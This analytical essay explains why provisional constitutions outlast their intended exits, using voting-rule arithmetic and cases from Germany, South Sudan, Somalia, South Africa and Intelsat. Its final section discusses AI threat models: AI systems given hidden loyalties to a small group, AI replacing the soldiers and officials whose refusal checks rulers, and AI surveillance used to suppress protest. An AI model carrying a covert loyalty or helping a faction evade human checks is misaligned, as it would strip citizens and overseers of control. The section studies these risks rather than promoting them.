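Suppose replacing a settlement requires the agreement of *n* parties, and each favours replacement with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as *n* grows.

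| Required parties | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Three parties agree about half the time and ten about one time in nine. For ten parties to have an even chance of agreeing, each would need to be about 93 per cent likely to favour replacement.

Real parties do not decide independently, because the same events affect all of them. Suppose the country is in crisis half the time, when every party wants a new settlement, and calm the other half, when each wants one with a probability of 0.6. Each party still favours replacement 80 per cent of the time, but the chance that all ten agree rises from 11 per cent to just over 50. Conflicting interests make agreement less likely. If each party objects a fifth of the time, but never at the same time as another, three parties agree only 40 per cent of the time and five never agree.

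Negotiators also write a text to win the consent they need. If 25 governments each had an independent 0.8 probability of agreeing, all of them would agree about once in 265 attempts. Yet the 25 members of the European Union agreed on a reform treaty in 2004. As König and Finke (2007) explain, it was a modest text that kept as much of the previous treaty as it changed. French and Dutch voters, who had taken no part in the bargaining, then rejected it.

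Tsebelis looks at what the veto players want as well as how many there are. Suppose an interim order has four provinces, and each party will accept any number closer to its ideal than four is. One party wants seven provinces, so it accepts anything from five to nine. Another wants ten, so it accepts anything from five to fifteen. Both would accept five to nine. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that could replace the existing rules the "winset".

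A third party that wants eight provinces changes nothing, because it accepts everything the first two can agree on. Tsebelis calls this absorption in *Veto Players* (2002) and warns that counting vetoes alone can mislead. But a party that wants five provinces will accept only five, and one that wants three will block every increase. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

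The cost of reopening a settlement also rules out some changes that parties would otherwise accept, since they will not go through a long negotiation to make a small change. In the example, the party that wants five provinces might think one extra province is not worth the trouble. A good estimate therefore needs each party's position on the main disputes, and some allowance for parties changing their minds during the talks. Ganghof (2003) points out that veto player arguments take preferences as given, so they cannot explain such changes.

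### What happens if the talks fail

The reversion point is the situation that follows automatically if the parties reach no new agreement. Tsebelis calls it the "default solution" and notes that it need not be the existing rules. In most provisional orders, however, the interim rules continue, so the holder has the least to fear from a failure to agree.

In the base example, the new settlement is worth 46 to A and 42 each to B and C, or 130 in total. Suppose the three can divide that total differently by trading offices and revenue. B and C each need more than 34 to agree, because continuing is worth 30 to each of them and the talks cost each of them 4. They can therefore offer A almost 62. A needs more than 44, so many divisions would satisfy all three.

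Now suppose continuing is worth 60 to A. A will refuse anything up to 64, and the others cannot offer that much without making themselves worse off. But if failed talks led to an election that A expected to lose, leaving it with only 25, A would accept anything above 29. Changing what happens when talks fail can therefore do more to produce a deal than improving the offer. A sunset clause, which ends an arrangement on a set date unless somebody renews it, affects bargaining in this way.

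Varol writes that in Poland after communism, the upper house of parliament had lost its original purpose, but the drafters of the new constitution kept it because it had a veto over the document and would not vote for its own abolition. Constitutional negotiators also can't look for a better partner, as a buyer can when a seller asks too much. A party that is comfortable with what happens if talks fail can therefore hold out for a long time.

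Analysts assessing a real case can ask each party what it expects to happen the day after talks collapse. If the holder expects the interim rules to continue and the opposition expects foreign donors to cut off the holder's money, each may wait for the other to give way.

### How much of the old text comes back

Keeping old clauses can save negotiators a lot of trouble, which is one reason for what Varol calls constitutional stickiness. According to figures he cites, an average of 81 per cent of a constitution's content matches the previous version after a replacement, and 97 per cent after an amendment.

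Egypt's 1971 constitution reserved half the seats in the legislature for workers and farmers, a rule left over from the country's socialist period. The 2012 constitution, written after a revolution, kept the rule. The 2014 constitution reduced it to "appropriate representation" in the first parliament elected under it. The powerful presidency, which many people blamed for decades of authoritarian rule, survived both rewrites. When the southern American states seceded, their constitution repeated much of the U.S. Constitution, including some of its most disputed clauses.

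Even drafters who make a real break with the old order reuse parts of its constitution. The American constitution of 1787 kept clauses from the Articles of Confederation and all the powers the Articles had given Congress. West Germany's drafters in 1949 rejected the Nazi past and left out the parts of the earlier Weimar constitution they blamed for it, but reused other parts.

Elkins and colleagues found that, across 92 features, new constitutions had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 for texts before and after amendment. A moderate correlation can still go with a high rate of matching, because most constitutions leave out many of the same things. If every text contained 28 per cent of the features on a checklist, two unrelated texts would match on about 60 per cent of the list by chance, and two with a correlation of 0.53 would match on about 81 per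 cent. The 81 per cent figure therefore exaggerates how much drafters deliberately keep.

Stickiness lowers the cost of reopening a settlement, because parties who expect most clauses to survive have fewer to fight over and less to fear. It also leaves them less to gain, since the new text would closely resemble the old one.

### What the survival of constitutions shows

The cost of reopening a settlement doesn't make most constitutions permanent. Elkins and colleagues assembled the histories of 792 constitutional systems, including interim ones, in independent states from 1789 to 2006. By 2006, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. Half were gone within 18 years (19 in the group's later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*), and only 19 per cent reached 50. They lasted 17 years on average, but the average was 32 in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin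 America and 10.2 in Africa.

The risk of replacement was highest at around 10 and 35 years, and stayed fairly high until the constitutions were nearly 50. Pooling constitutions of different durability tends to make the measured risk fall with age, even if no single constitution becomes harder to replace. A risk that stays high for decades is therefore evidence against the typical constitution quickly becoming harder to replace. However, most of these constitutions were meant to last, so the pattern may not apply to provisional orders.

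Ease of amendment made one of the largest differences to how long constitutions lasted. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how often it would be amended if other conditions were average. Constitutions well above the average for ease had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for those equally far below it. Constitutions also tended to last longer where courts had the power to interpret them.

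Their explanation is that a leader who can change one clause has less reason to discard the whole text. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia amended their constitutions to allow their own re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Chávez in Venezuela faced legislatures that would not pass such amendments, and replaced the constitutions instead. The figures do not prove cause and effect, since countries with calmer politics may both choose easier procedures and keep their constitutions longer.

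An investigator should estimate how hard it is to amend a settlement separately from how hard it is to replace it, because a settlement that is easy to amend may still be hard to replace.

Public approval also seems to help a constitution last. Constitutions that went to a referendum or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies, but not in autocracies, where a vote may be a poor measure of public support. Elkins and colleagues had no direct measure of how many groups took part in the drafting. Wide approval probably gives a constitution more defenders, so an interim text that voters endorsed would be harder to reopen than one that only a president signed.

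Constitutions with longer texts lasted slightly longer, contrary to the expectation that detail would make them end sooner by leaving less room to adapt. One possible reason is that a detailed text records more bargains, and replacing it puts all of them at risk.

### Good and bad settlements get the same protection

A high reopening cost deters attempts to change good and bad settlements alike. Suppose reopening would cost each party 7. In one country the interim rules are fair, and a faction with a temporary majority could gain 5 by rewriting them. In another the rules are poor, and every party would gain 6 from better ones. Neither change happens. The cost prevents changes that bring small gains, whoever receives them, but not changes that bring large gains, even if the gains go to a faction that can impose its terms.

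This protection has benefits. When Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years so that the dead would not govern the living, James Madison replied that each new drafting would encourage factions and undermine stability. People also need to know the rules before they can invest or plan, and on many questions having a settled answer matters more than having the best one. Elkins and colleagues add that institutions take time to work as written. Mexico's 1917 constitution did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, and real electoral competition came only in the 1990s.

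They also found that foreign direct investment averaged $1.54 billion a year in countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years, and $0.38 billion in the others. They draw no causal conclusion, and rich, peaceful countries would attract more investment anyway.

The case for stability is weaker for a provisional order than for an ordinary constitution, because the order's founders told people to expect a replacement and some will have relied on that promise. A minority that accepted a poor interim deal because it was temporary loses more each year the deal continues. Reopening the deal may still do more harm than good, but leaving it in place makes the minority bear the burden of everyone else's stability.

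### Raising the cost in the base example

Suppose the value of the new settlement and the value of continuing stay the same, but the political climate worsens. The parties trust one another less, so they expect more clauses to come under attack and more confusion during the changeover. The reopening cost for each party might change like this:

| Part of the cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating time | 1 | 1 |
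| Drafting and ratification | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Settled clauses contested again | 1 | 2 |
| Risk of a worse deal | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertain authority | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total (*c*) | 4 | 7 |

The exit condition then gives:

| Party | New settlement (*N*) | Continuing (*K*) | Reopening cost (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (holder) | 46 | 40 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 42 | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 42 | 30 | 7 | 5 |

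A refuses because its reopening cost exceeds the 6 it would gain, not because it has become more comfortable under the interim rules or changed its opinion of the new settlement. The order therefore stays, although the parties would still gain 9 between them by replacing it. Offering A a better constitution might change its decision, but so would any step that brought its reopening cost below 6. For example, the parties could agree at the start to leave certain clauses alone. If that cut A's expected loss from contested clauses from 2 to 0.5, its net gain would be 0.5 and it would consent, provided it believed the others would keep to the agreement.

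## Telling the mechanisms apart in real cases

In the worked examples, every mechanism led A to refuse and the order to stay, so nobody could identify the mechanism in a real country from that outcome alone. Better evidence comes from who defends the interim order, how widespread the resistance is, and what would change people's minds.

| Mechanism | Who defends the interim order | Opposition to replacement | If the holder loses power | What would shift it |
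|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | People who have built on its rules, such as judges, firms, officials and parties on both sides | Broad | The order stays | A successor that keeps the staff, contracts and wording |
| Beneficiaries who control the exit | People whose offices or income depend on it | Narrow | Replacement becomes likelier, unless the new holder has the same stake | Loss of their control over drafting, timing, force or money, or compensation they can trust |
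| Status quo bias | People with nothing to lose, as well as people with something to lose | Broad but often weak | The order stays | A neutral comparison, or a replacement date that people believe |
| Reopening cost | Few people, since most would like a new settlement but not the talks | Broad against starting, narrow against the result | The order stays, and talks may become riskier | A shorter agenda, fewer vetoes, or a worse outcome for those who stall |

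A change of holder is the most useful test, because it happens on a known date and should matter under only one of the mechanisms. It can still mislead, because a new president may acquire the old one's reasons for staying, and an election will not remove the beneficiaries if every established party benefits from the interim rules.

We can separate the other three mechanisms by asking how people would respond if a finished settlement appeared tomorrow and needed no negotiation. People deterred only by the difficulty of reopening negotiations would accept it at once. People who had built on the interim rules would hesitate because they would have to rebuild. People with status quo bias would also hesitate, but they would defend the new settlement instead if it had been in force all along.

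### Germany: an exit that stayed shut for forty years

In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors authorised the leaders of the western German states to call an assembly to write a constitution. The leaders feared that a constitution for half the country would make its division permanent, so they agreed only to a "Basic Law". Delegates from the state parliaments drafted it, and ten of the eleven parliaments approved it, without a referendum. It took effect in May 1949, and its preamble described it as an order for a transitional period.

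Under Article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people came into force. Article 23 offered a different route to unity by allowing other parts of Germany to join under the Basic Law as it stood, as the Saarland did in 1957.

East Germany could take neither route until the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Many Social Democrats then wanted a new all-German constitution under Article 146. But in East Germany's March 1990 election, an alliance that favoured quick accession won 48 per cent of the vote, and the Social Democrats won 22 per cent. The East German parliament voted for accession in August by 294 to 62, and on 3 October the Basic Law became the constitution of the whole country.

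Increasing returns fit this case best. The chancellorship had passed from the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats in 1969 and back in 1982, and neither change weakened the Basic Law. Courts had been interpreting it for nearly forty years, and West Germany's states, parties and firms had organised themselves around it. East Germans had not, but they had a great deal to gain from coordination, because acceding let them join about 62 million people who already shared a currency, a court system and membership of the European Community.

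Reopening costs mattered too, because a constitutional convention might easily have outlasted the opportunity for unification. Thousands of East Germans were moving west every week, and nobody knew how long the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would be able to agree to it. Hardliners did try to overthrow him in August 1991.

Later events help separate the two explanations. The unification treaty recommended that parliament consider, within two years, changes to the Basic Law and a possible referendum under Article 146. A commission of 64 members from both houses took up the question in 1992. By then the emergency was over, so any obstacle that came only from haste should have shrunk. The commission still did not recommend a referendum, and the changes that followed in 1994 were modest. This fits increasing returns, but the outcome may also reflect the voting rule. Each recommendation needed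 a two-thirds majority, so the Christian Democrats and their allies could block a referendum that others wanted.

The strongest objection to this reading is that Germans may simply have approved of the Basic Law. Almost all eligible East Germans voted, and they could choose among parties with different plans. But they were choosing a currency and a timetable as much as a constitution, and West Germans never had a separate vote on the question. Germany therefore came closer than most countries with a provisional order to comparing that order with the alternatives, but it did not quite do so.

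The long wait made the mechanisms reinforce each other. While the Soviet Union held East Germany, goodwill in the West could not have brought about the free decision that Article 146 required. That was delay rather than hardening, but people meanwhile kept building on the interim text. By the time the exit opened, the existing rules were worth far more than in 1949, and a convention looked slow and risky compared with accession, which needed no new text. Article 146 is still in the Basic Law in a revised form, so the formal exit remains open.

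### South Sudan: a president at every stage of the exit

South Sudan's transitional constitution took effect at independence on 9 July 2011. According to the text in Constitute Project's *South Sudan 2011* (2011), it stays in force until the country adopts a permanent constitution, and the president has a part in every stage of producing one:

1. The president sets up a review commission within six months and appoints its members.
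2. The commission gives the president a draft within a year.
3. The president convenes a conference to debate the draft and appoints the delegates, whom parties, religious bodies and other groups nominate. The conference has six months.
4. The president puts the approved draft before the legislature, which has three months to adopt it.
5. The president signs it.

These time limits add up to 27 months, so meeting them would have produced a permanent constitution by about October 2013. But no article on the process lets anyone else act if the president misses a step.

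Civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013 between forces loyal to the president, Salva Kiir, and followers of his rival, Riek Machar. A peace deal signed in 2015 soon collapsed. Another, in 2018, created a power-sharing government and required a permanent constitution and a census before the first national elections. Those elections have still not taken place. In allAfrica's *South Sudan's First Elections Won't Be Perfect* (2026), Jan Pospisil, who studies the transition, counts postponements in 2022 and 2024, and writes that leaders justified each extension by promising to complete the remaining tasks but never completed them. In allAfrica's *Credible Elections Are No Longer Possible in South Sudan* (2026), two analysts at the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, count five postponements since 2013.

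Events moved quickly in 2026:

- On 22 July, amendments to the 2018 deal removed the constitution and the census as conditions for elections. The Institute's analysts say that Kiir made this change unilaterally.
- On 2 September, Kiir signed the matching constitutional amendment, the thirteenth. Chang (2026), in *Inside President Kiir’s Latest Constitutional Amendment*, lists its contents, which include a transition that runs to 22 February 2027. The amendment also deletes a clause that, in the 2011 text, gave the review commission a year to report.
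- On 15 September, Kiir dismissed the head of the election commission without giving a public reason, according to ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026).
- On 22 September, he dissolved the transitional government and the legislature. A law that he signed the same day kept him in office for the election period and removed every vice-president appointed under the 2018 deal, as Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports.
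- On 14 November, the commission moved the vote from 22 December to 11 February 2027. Its timetable gave no reason, according to ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026).

The new date appears to break a rule that Kiir had signed ten weeks earlier. Under the September amendment, the commission must hold the vote at least 60 days before the transition ends. The December date was 62 days before the end, but 11 February is only 11 days before it. Changing the rule again would require two-thirds of each house of the legislature, which Kiir has dissolved. *South Sudan Party Challenges Vote Delay* (Ncube, 2026) reports that one party, USAP, complained that the commission had cited no law for the move, and that USAP demanded an answer within seven days.

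Control by beneficiaries is the best explanation. Kiir influences the drafting and the timetable, and he commands the army. The stakes are also unusually large. *South Sudan at 15* (Benson-Strohmayer, 2026), which draws on fieldwork from 2020 to 2024, argues that the peace deals divided access to oil money, customs and other revenue among the elite, while soldiers and officials kept extracting payments from civilians. A businesswoman in the town of Wau described fierce competition for tax collector posts because the holders could skim money.

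Opposition to the constitution has narrowed over time. Political leaders agreed to the two-year extension of 2024, according to New Vision's *South Sudan sets December date for first post-independence elections* (2026), so at that stage Kiir's rivals also had offices to protect. Kiir has since driven Machar's wing out of the government and put Machar on trial for treason. Having lost its posts, Machar's party now insists on carrying out the 2018 deal in the promised sequence. Kiir, who kept his post, has abandoned that sequence.

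The rival explanation, that South Sudan was unable to carry out the transition, is a serious one. The country has been through years of war, has more than 2.5 million internally displaced people, and has never had enough money to prepare a vote. Lasuba (2026), in *South Sudan's constitutional shortcut to elections*, points out that parliament can amend a clause in one sitting but cannot build a unified army that quickly. On this view, leaders kept changing the rules because that was the only part of the transition they could manage.

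One way to test this is to look at steps that needed hardly any money. The government could have consulted the review commission before changing the 2018 deal, as the deal required according to an EU diplomat quoted by Lasuba. It could also have kept the election commission's head in place or given a reason for the dismissal. Poverty explains the missing census, but it doesn't explain why the government took none of these steps.

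Separating the election from the constitution helps explain why Kiir would push for a vote even if he wants nothing to change. A president who expects to win, with his main rival under house arrest, can end the transitional government without giving up the transitional constitution or his powers under it. *Constitutional Bill Tabled Before Parliament to Clear Way for December Elections* (Nibramich, 2026) reports that the amendment bill also provided for a five-year presidential term. The minister of cabinet affairs says that constitution-making will continue under the elected government, and he may be right. Pospisil, though critical of the preparations, thinks another extension would solve even less than a flawed election. But only the election put pressure on leaders to finish the constitution, and that pressure is now gone. A new deadline for the draft soon after the vote, enforceable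 by someone other than the president, would be good evidence against this reading.

The mechanisms also reinforce one another in South Sudan. Office brings in so much money that people fight to keep it, and the fighting makes constitutional talks more dangerous and expensive. Each postponement then gives officeholders more time to collect that money. The thirteen amendments probably also reduced the pressure for a new constitution.

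### Somalia: opponents who defend the provisional text

Somalia's provisional constitution of 2012 has survived two changes of president, in 2017 and 2022. If one leader's private stake had been the main obstacle to the constitutional review, it should have sped up after that leader left. The review was already late by then and stayed late, so the difficulty of reopening the settlement looks like a better explanation. The federal government and the member states disagreed about how to divide power and revenue, and a new settlement would have been hard to enforce without the states' consent. After the federal parliament approved the first group of amendments in March 2024, Puntland, one of the oldest and strongest states, announced that it would govern itself until a constitution was approved in a referendum that included Puntland.

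But a change of president is weak evidence when each new president acquires the same stake. In April 2021 the lower house of parliament voted to give President Mohamed Abdullahi Mohamed two more years. Fighting broke out in the capital, and the house reversed the vote within weeks. Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, then in opposition, was among those who resisted the extension. He became president in 2022, and the amendments of March 2026 lengthened his term by a year. Presidents seem to want more time in office more because they hold the office than because of who they are.

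The dispute over that extra year reached the Supreme Court. On 5 November 2026 it held that the terms of the president and parliament had expired and ordered elections within 90 days (Garowe Online, *Supreme Court rules president, parliament terms expired, orders elections within 90 days*, 2026). The deadline falls in early February 2027. The chief justice had lost the post shortly before the expected ruling. The judgment, only five pages long, challenged the legal basis for Mohamud's plan to stay another year (Guled, *As U.N. Political Mission Ends, Somalia's President Faces a Test of Power*, 2026). Some lawmakers had already called on him to step down (Garowe Online, *Lawmakers call on president to step down, citing constitutional breach*, 2026).

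Somalis now disagree even about which constitution they have. Ali (2026) explains in *Does Somalia Have Two Constitutions?* that many argue the 2012 text is still in force, while others point to the amended version that both houses approved. People who decide against reopening a settlement fear a period of uncertain authority like this one.

The difficulty of reopening the arrangement therefore explains most of the ten-year delay, and the holder's interest explains much of what went wrong at the end. Disagreement with the states kept the review open, which let a president attach a longer term to its final stage. The longer term gave his opponents a reason to reject the whole package, including clauses they might otherwise have accepted.

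Somalia also shows a weakness in the table. Some people now defend the 2012 text because they need its four-year limit to get the president out, though they gain nothing from keeping things provisional. An investigator who assumed that the defenders of an interim order are its beneficiaries would misread this case. It is safer to ask which clause people are defending, and whether they would still defend it if somebody else held office.

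### South Africa: a deadline, agreed principles and a court

The negotiators who wrote South Africa's interim constitution in 1993 planned its replacement in unusual detail. They included the National Party, which had run the apartheid state, and the African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win the first election open to all races. The interim constitution took effect on 27 April 1994, the first day of general voting in that election. The 490 members of the new parliament's two houses then sat together as a Constitutional Assembly, with two years to adopt a final constitution by a two-thirds majority. The final text had to comply with 34 principles that the negotiators had already agreed on, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that it did.

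The negotiators also decided what would happen if the assembly failed:

1. If a draft won a majority but not two-thirds, a panel of experts would try to amend it so that it could pass.
2. If that did not work, a simple majority could send a draft to the voters, once the court had certified it. It would need 60 per cent in the referendum.
3. If the voters rejected it, or the assembly produced no draft in time, the president had to dissolve parliament. A new assembly would then have one year, and would need only 60 per cent to pass a text.

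The ANC held 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds but comfortably above 60 per cent, so smaller parties could expect a weaker bargaining position after a failure. The ANC also had reason to avoid a failure, since it would have to fight another election and might lose seats. Stalling therefore had little appeal for either side, whereas in South Sudan the president could stay in office while the deadlines passed.

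The assembly adopted a text on 8 May 1996, just inside its deadline, by 421 votes to 2 with 10 abstentions. In September the court refused to certify it, partly because the text gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had. The assembly revised the text in October, the court approved the new version on 4 December, and the final constitution took effect in February 1997.

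Control of the exit explains this success better than any other mechanism, because the ANC, the main holder, gained by ending the interim order. The interim rules entitled any party with at least 20 seats in the lower house to places in the cabinet. Under a permanent constitution, the ANC could govern alone once a transitional period ended in 1999, and its share of the vote made it likely to stay in office.

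The National Party had far more to fear. It controlled the state until 1994, and after that it could not stop a determined majority by votes alone. It gave up its position in return for protections that did not rest entirely on the ANC's goodwill. A court would enforce the 34 principles, civil servants had guarantees about their jobs, and people who had committed political crimes could obtain amnesty. These protections partly solved the commitment problem. In its first judgment, the court sent back a text that 421 members had supported, which showed that the protection was real.

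None of this proves that the design caused the success. Political violence had killed thousands of people during the negotiations, so both sides knew how bad failure could be. The ANC also chose to obey the court. A ruling party that expected to lose the next election, or had soldiers willing to ignore judges, might not have followed the same rules.

The other mechanisms mostly favoured replacement. In two years, officials had time to learn from the interim rules but not to become very dependent on them, and the new constitution kept the Constitutional Court and much of the bill of rights. The principles had settled many questions in advance, which made reopening the constitution less difficult. The interim text stayed in force until the new one took effect, so there was no gap in authority. Adoption did not require every party's agreement, so the Inkatha Freedom Party, which held 48 seats,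 could not stop it by boycotting the assembly. If the rules had required unanimity, Inkatha might have kept the interim constitution in place for years.

### Intelsat: why the United States gave up its majority

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began with an arrangement that strongly favoured the United States, its most powerful member. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system by itself. In 1962 its government instead set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build one with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes what followed.

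The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964. Members shared the cost of the satellites and voted according to their expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. That gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but never below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass without it. Comsat managed the system.

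The United States could not govern alone either. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of its own, which meant some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

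The interim agreements were quick to negotiate because they were temporary. The United States' partners accepted its majority in return for a specific commitment to negotiate again, and both sides expected the later terms to be less favorable to the United States. The commitment required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives and the United States to convene a conference. It also required the definitive agreements to protect members' investments and let every member help decide policy.

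| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1968 | The committee submits its report on the alternatives |
| February–March 1969 | The first conference sets an agenda and voting rules |
| February–March 1970 | Japan and Australia offer a compromise at the second conference, and a working group starts drafting from it |
| April–May 1971 | The final conference agrees on the text, settling open points by two-thirds votes |
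| August 1971 | The agreements open for signature |
| December 1972 | Two-thirds of the members have signed |
| February 1973 | The definitive agreements take effect |

The United States lost a good deal under the definitive agreements. They capped its vote at 40 per cent, however much it used the system. Management passed from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff in a transition that lasted until 1979. Washington had also wanted to keep a ban on separate regional systems, but the agreements created a procedure for approving them. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also gave states an assembly in which each had one vote and major decisions needed two-thirds of those present and voting.

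The promise alone cannot explain why the United States accepted this. The 1964 agreement aimed for definitive arrangements by the start of 1970, but it was to stay in force until they were ready. The United States would keep its majority in the meantime, so it had more reason than anyone to let the talks drag on.

Washington's aims provide a better explanation. It hoped to win influence in developing countries, beat the Soviet Union to a global system, and prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. A majority of the votes was useful, but the cooperation of other countries was essential. They had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and a system that looked like an American possession would have been poor propaganda. Keeping the interim rules could have offended the governments the project was meant to attract. By 1969 the satellites covered every inhabited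 continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing, so the United States had already gained much of what it wanted from its early control.

The new agreement's stated purpose was to "continue and carry forward on a definitive basis" the system already in orbit. It let the members keep the satellites, the ground stations and the growing network of users, which all passed to the successor. Their value grew as more countries joined and did not depend on the interim voting rules. Increasing returns therefore gave the United States a reason to agree to terms that would keep its partners in the system.

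Comsat benefited most clearly from the interim arrangement and stood to lose its management role, but the definitive treaty was an agreement between governments. The American government had to weigh Comsat's loss against its relations with dozens of allies and potential allies. If one body had held both the management contract and the final say over the treaty, the outcome might have been different.

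Some evidence suggests that the beneficiaries held out for a while. The definitive agreements took effect three years later than planned, and Comsat remained manager for about fifteen years in all. The concession was also limited. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could still block any decision that required two-thirds, and the American armed forces had separate satellites that Intelsat did not control. The United States gave up a majority in an organisation that mattered to it, but never risked its security or its government's hold on office, so Intelsat is a weaker precedent for rulers who would lose power altogether.

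### How far five cases can go

These five cases cannot show how often each mechanism operates. They are well known and have clear outcomes, while obscure interim orders that ended on time were unlikely to be selected. Zulueta-Fülscher's count of interim constitutions is a much better guide to how often the exit works, although it does not show why.

Hindsight also makes it easy to find a powerful beneficiary in a country where the exit failed, and to decide that the holder in South Africa was secure. It would be fairer to fill in the table before the outcome is known. This can be done now for South Sudan and Somalia, where elections are due in February 2027.

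The table is least useful for separating an order that lasts through increasing returns from one that lasts because it is good. Both have broad support and survive changes of government, and people living under either may sincerely praise its rules. In Germany, the same court rulings made the Basic Law work better and made it harder to replace.

Looking at which clauses other countries copied offers some help, because those countries had no stake in keeping the original text. Under the Basic Law, parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time, a rule meant to prevent the instability of the 1920s. Spain adopted a version of it in 1978 and Hungary in 1990. Their drafters had no German case law or contracts to protect, so they presumably thought the rule was a good one. Such copying is evidence that a single clause is good, but much weaker evidence about whether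 Germans would have chosen the whole text again in 1990 if they had been starting from nothing.

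## How advanced AI changes the holders' control of the exit

When Salva Kiir dissolves a legislature, he needs soldiers to guard the building, clerks to stop the salaries, and workers to keep producing the oil that funds the government. Every holder depends on people like these, and if enough of them refuse, the holder loses control of the exit regardless of the constitution. The main argument about advanced AI is that machines could do this work, which would let a holder ignore people's refusal.

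### The people a ruler needs

In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet army and security service joined the coup against Gorbachev, but elite units refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that capable AI systems could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of thousands of people. Leaders could deploy systems that are openly loyal to them. Insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that others believe are neutral, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Open loyalty is probably the most likely route under a provisional order, because the holder already has the legal authority to equip the army and the ministries. Others might not recognise the purchases as preparation for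 a coup until the date for leaving had passed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without a coup. It argues that states have served their people partly because they depended on them. A government that relies on taxes has reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, and both soldiers and officials can use their own judgement about orders. AI could weaken all these constraints even if governments adopted it for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with rival states, saving money, and replacing officials who take bribes or build their own power bases. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from voters. In a provisional order, parties might keep their legal vetoes but lose the means to enforce them.

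The best historical evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so nobody has yet observed a government that needs neither.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. People who see their leverage disappearing may organise against it, and the conflict could change whether or how governments adopt AI. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But resistance has to come while the government still needs the people resisting, and some tools that make protest harder are already in use.

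### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurements of those tools. It examines whether facial-recognition AI helps Chinese local governments limit unrest, using data on 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*).

Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after an incident of unrest. The places with the most unrest therefore tended to buy the most AI, so directly comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather conditions that make a local incident more likely when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and tested whether those conditions led to fewer incidents where the police already had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of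 police AI, a typical difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect, so surveillance is a more likely explanation than general modernisation.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Machines had therefore begun to replace some street police in the 2010s.

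The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in its simplest version it passes only a lenient statistical test. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their study covers protest, and human officers still made the arrests, so it doesn't show whether an army or a civil service could operate without people.

An interim government would not need the latest technology to try something similar. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help authoritarian rule in different kinds of regime. Features such as merged databases, gaps in oversight and too much reliance on automation recurred in democracies as well as autocracies, and did not depend on the AI being accurate or advanced.

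### Making the holder's spending more effective

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of landowners and citizens, *φ* is how much power the landowners get for each unit they spend. Automated surveillance or weapons would raise it. In the earlier example, *φ* was 2, so five landowners who spent 20 in total had a power of 40. Suppose that every 20 units of power halve the citizens' chance of winning, so that they win a quarter of the time when the landowners' power is 40.

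Landowners stop spending when one more unit would cost more than it is likely to bring back. If *φ* doubles and winning is worth the same as before, they go on until each extra unit of power adds half as much to their chance of winning. With these odds, that happens when their power reaches 60. (The value of winning would really fall very slightly, because democracy becomes cheaper to offset.)

| Effectiveness (*φ*) | Landowners' power without democracy | Citizens' chance of winning | Spending without democracy | Spending with democracy |
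|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 60 | 12.5% | 15 | 17.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 6.25% | 10 | 11.25 |

The landowners win more often and spend less. Democracy still adds 10 to the citizens' strength, but cancelling that advantage now costs the landowners 1.25 instead of 5. A holder with effective AI could therefore tolerate elections and courts that would once have been too expensive to defeat.

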